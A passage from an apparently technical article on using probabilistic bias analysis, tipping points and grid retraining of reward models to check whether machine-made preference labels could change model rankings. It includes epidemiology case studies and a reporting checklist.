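The shape of a distribution can introduce unintended assumptions. Lash and colleagues call the uniform distribution "exceptionally unrealistic" because it treats all values inside its range as equally likely and a value just outside it as impossible. Triangular distributions avoid the sudden drop, but they still rule out all values beyond their limits.

Alternatively, the owner can fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the odds that a label is machine-made, π / (1 − π). If an expert is 95% sure that π is between 10% and 50%, the odds range from 1/9 to 1, and the curve is centered at odds of 1/3, or a π of 25%. The triangular distribution covered the same range but was centered at 30%, so the choice of shape also changes the result a little.

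Related quantities should also be drawn jointly. If the owner uses one detector on labels from two vendors, a high sensitivity for one vendor usually means a high sensitivity for the other. Drawing the two sensitivities independently would produce many unlikely combinations and exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference between the vendors.

Some draws may be impossible. For example, a specificity of 75% for the invented detector would make the estimate of π negative. Lash and colleagues consider discarding such draws fairly harmless if they are rare and the analyst reports how many were discarded. If they are common, the distributions probably conflict with the data. Goldstein and colleagues point out that discarding impossible draws is only a partial solution, because the remaining draws all count equally even though some fit the data much better than others. A full Bayesian analysis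 would give the better-fitting draws more weight.

### Two applications in epidemiology

*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* (Wu, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) used probabilistic bias analysis to estimate how many Americans had caught the coronavirus by April 18, 2020. There were 721,245 confirmed cases, but most people had never been tested. The researchers chose distributions for seven quantities, including test sensitivity (between 65% and 100%, with a mean of 86%) and specificity (between 99.98% and 100%). From 10,000 draws, they estimated about 6.5 million infections, with a simulation interval of 2.2 to 14.9 million.

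The researchers then tried seven alternative sets of distributions, and only one noticeably changed the result. It assumed that more of the untested people with mild or no symptoms would have tested positive. However, none of the alternatives changed the test's specificity, so they don't show that the result is stable when specificity changes. The researchers may have been right to treat false positives as very rare, but the correction applies the false positive rate to the whole population, so a specificity of 99% would have removed more than three million cases, about half of the estimate.

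*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows why one bias analysis may not be enough. The study compared 399,615 US patients who had a stress-related diagnosis with the same number of similar patients who did not. Some patients in the second group had probably been under severe stress that no doctor recorded, which would hide a real effect of stress. The researchers assumed that every recorded diagnosis was correct and that records captured between 75% and 95% of cases, with values from 80% to 90% most likely. They made 20,000 draws for each disease.

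The correction barely changed the result for eczema. Patients with a stress diagnosis developed it at 1.02 times the rate of the comparison group before the correction and 1.03 times after. The tipping point was more informative, because if stress really raised the rate by 30%, 91% of the comparison group would need to have had unrecorded stress to produce the observed 1.02. For hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps under the skin, the figure was only 29%.

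The correction also raised the estimate for hidradenitis suppurativa from 1.20 to 1.25, with a simulation interval of 1.17 to 1.34. That interval covered only the error Curman and colleagues had modeled, unrecorded stress. They also tested 22 outcomes that stress should not affect, such as bunions, and found a statistically significant association for ten of them. When they adjusted the original estimate of 1.20 for the bias these associations suggested, it fell to 1.17, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.37, and no longer met their threshold for significance. Similarly, an interval based on π and θ_M does not account for the possibility that annotators used AI mainly on hard comparisons.

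### Steering the answer

The main criticism of probabilistic bias analysis is that analysts can get the answer they want by choosing suitable distributions. A company that sells model A could put π at around 10% and report that A is almost certainly ahead, while a competitor could put it at around 50% and report that B is probably ahead. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias*, which applied the method to a clinical trial, describes its use of the method as "largely subjective."

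This can happen without dishonesty. Lash and colleagues warn that experts are often overconfident and favor values that support their own views. A later paper, *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (Lash, Ahern and colleagues, 2021), examined three published analyses that fell short of good practice. It did not accuse anyone of manipulation. Common faults were poorly chosen values, little exploration of the uncertainty, and no clear model, worked example or code. Few readers can spot such faults, because the method is still unfamiliar. *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis* (2021) found that published applications were rare but increasing.

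One safeguard is to fix the distributions in a dated protocol before calculating any corrected result. This prevents analysts from adjusting them until A wins, but it doesn't make the original choices reasonable. Writing the protocol before calculating the tipping point also matters, because an owner who already knows that A loses its lead at 40% may become convinced that π can't be that high.

Analysts can also justify the distributions with data. Evidence about contamination in preference labels is scarce, so a distribution for π that reflects this uncertainty will usually be wide. The distribution for θ_M is much easier to justify, because anyone can run the likely chatbots on the same comparisons. Even a small validation sample may be more useful than a long debate about π. If 15 of 50 randomly chosen labels were machine-made, the owner could rule out a π of 10% with some confidence.

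Publishing the tipping point is probably the best protection, because readers can apply their own view of π. The developers of A and B may never agree on a distribution for π, but they can agree that A leads if π is below 40% and θ_M is 64%. A tipping point is harder to interpret when several assumptions are in doubt, because many combinations could reverse the result. The table of tipping points for different values of θ_M handles two unknowns, but a third would make it unwieldy.

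### Retraining a reward model over a grid

An owner can also retrain a reward model under different assumptions about π and see which of its rankings change:

1. Choose several values of π, such as 0, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and two or more reference chatbots.
2. Train a reward model for each combination, using the mixture likelihood with π and the chatbot's scores fixed.
3. Score the same set of answer pairs with every model.
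4. For each pair, record the lowest π at which the preferred answer changes.

With two chatbots, this grid has nine combinations, because the choice of chatbot makes no difference when π is zero. Two training runs with identical settings can rank some pairs differently, so the owner should repeat each combination with a few random starting points. Three repetitions make 27 runs. Reversals are evidence that contamination matters only if they are clearly more common between values of π than between repetitions.

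The tipping-point formula shows roughly what to expect. The table adds two invented features to the earlier length example, and each row compares answers that are equally good apart from one feature:

| Feature | Recorded labels that favor it | Chatbot's choices that favor it | π at which the preference reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites its sources | 60% | 62% | 83% |
| Is longer | 56% | 70% | 30% |
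| Opens with an apology | 52% | 60% | 20% |

The reward model's preference for cited sources would hold across the whole grid, but its preference for apologies would not. The owner could spend any budget for supervised labels on pairs that differ in length or apologies. But the grid covers only the chatbots that the owner tries. If annotators used an untested chatbot with unusual preferences, a preference that came from that chatbot could still look stable across the grid.

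The same check works for leaderboards, where refitting the Bradley-Terry model takes far less computing. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a related test in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. It estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the order changes. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, it took 92 of 3,355.

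A change of leader after removing just two votes is a worst case, because contamination is unlikely to fall on exactly the two votes that matter most. In both votes, a leading model unexpectedly lost, once to the model ranked 43rd and once to the model ranked 45th. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Random replacement is closer to ordinary contamination, although a chatbot's choices are not random. If removing two votes can change the leader, the ranking's owner should probably report a tie instead of trying to correct the ranking.

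### What to report

Lash and colleagues list what epidemiologists should disclose about a bias analysis. Adapted to preference labels, a report should state:

- what counts as AI use, and what the owner did to prevent or detect it
- the uncorrected result, with the number of annotators as well as the number of labels
- the bounds and tipping points, with and without the chatbot's win rate
- the correction formula, with one draw worked through
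- the distribution for each unknown, the evidence for it and any alternatives that the owner rejected
- which chatbots supplied the reference labels, with their versions and prompts
- when the owner chose the distributions, and any later changes
- how many draws were impossible, and why
- the results of every scenario, including those that weaken the conclusion
- for a reward model, the share of test pairs that reverse at each π and between repeated runs
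- the code

Curman and colleagues give a good example of reporting a later change by stating that they added 20 of their 22 control outcomes only after peer review.

Lash and colleagues also advise stating the assumptions before the result and not presenting the analysis as proof. The owner of the invented data set might write, "If annotators used AI at random and copied a chatbot that prefers A 64% of the time, people prefer A unless more than 40% of the labels are machine-made. We could not measure that share."
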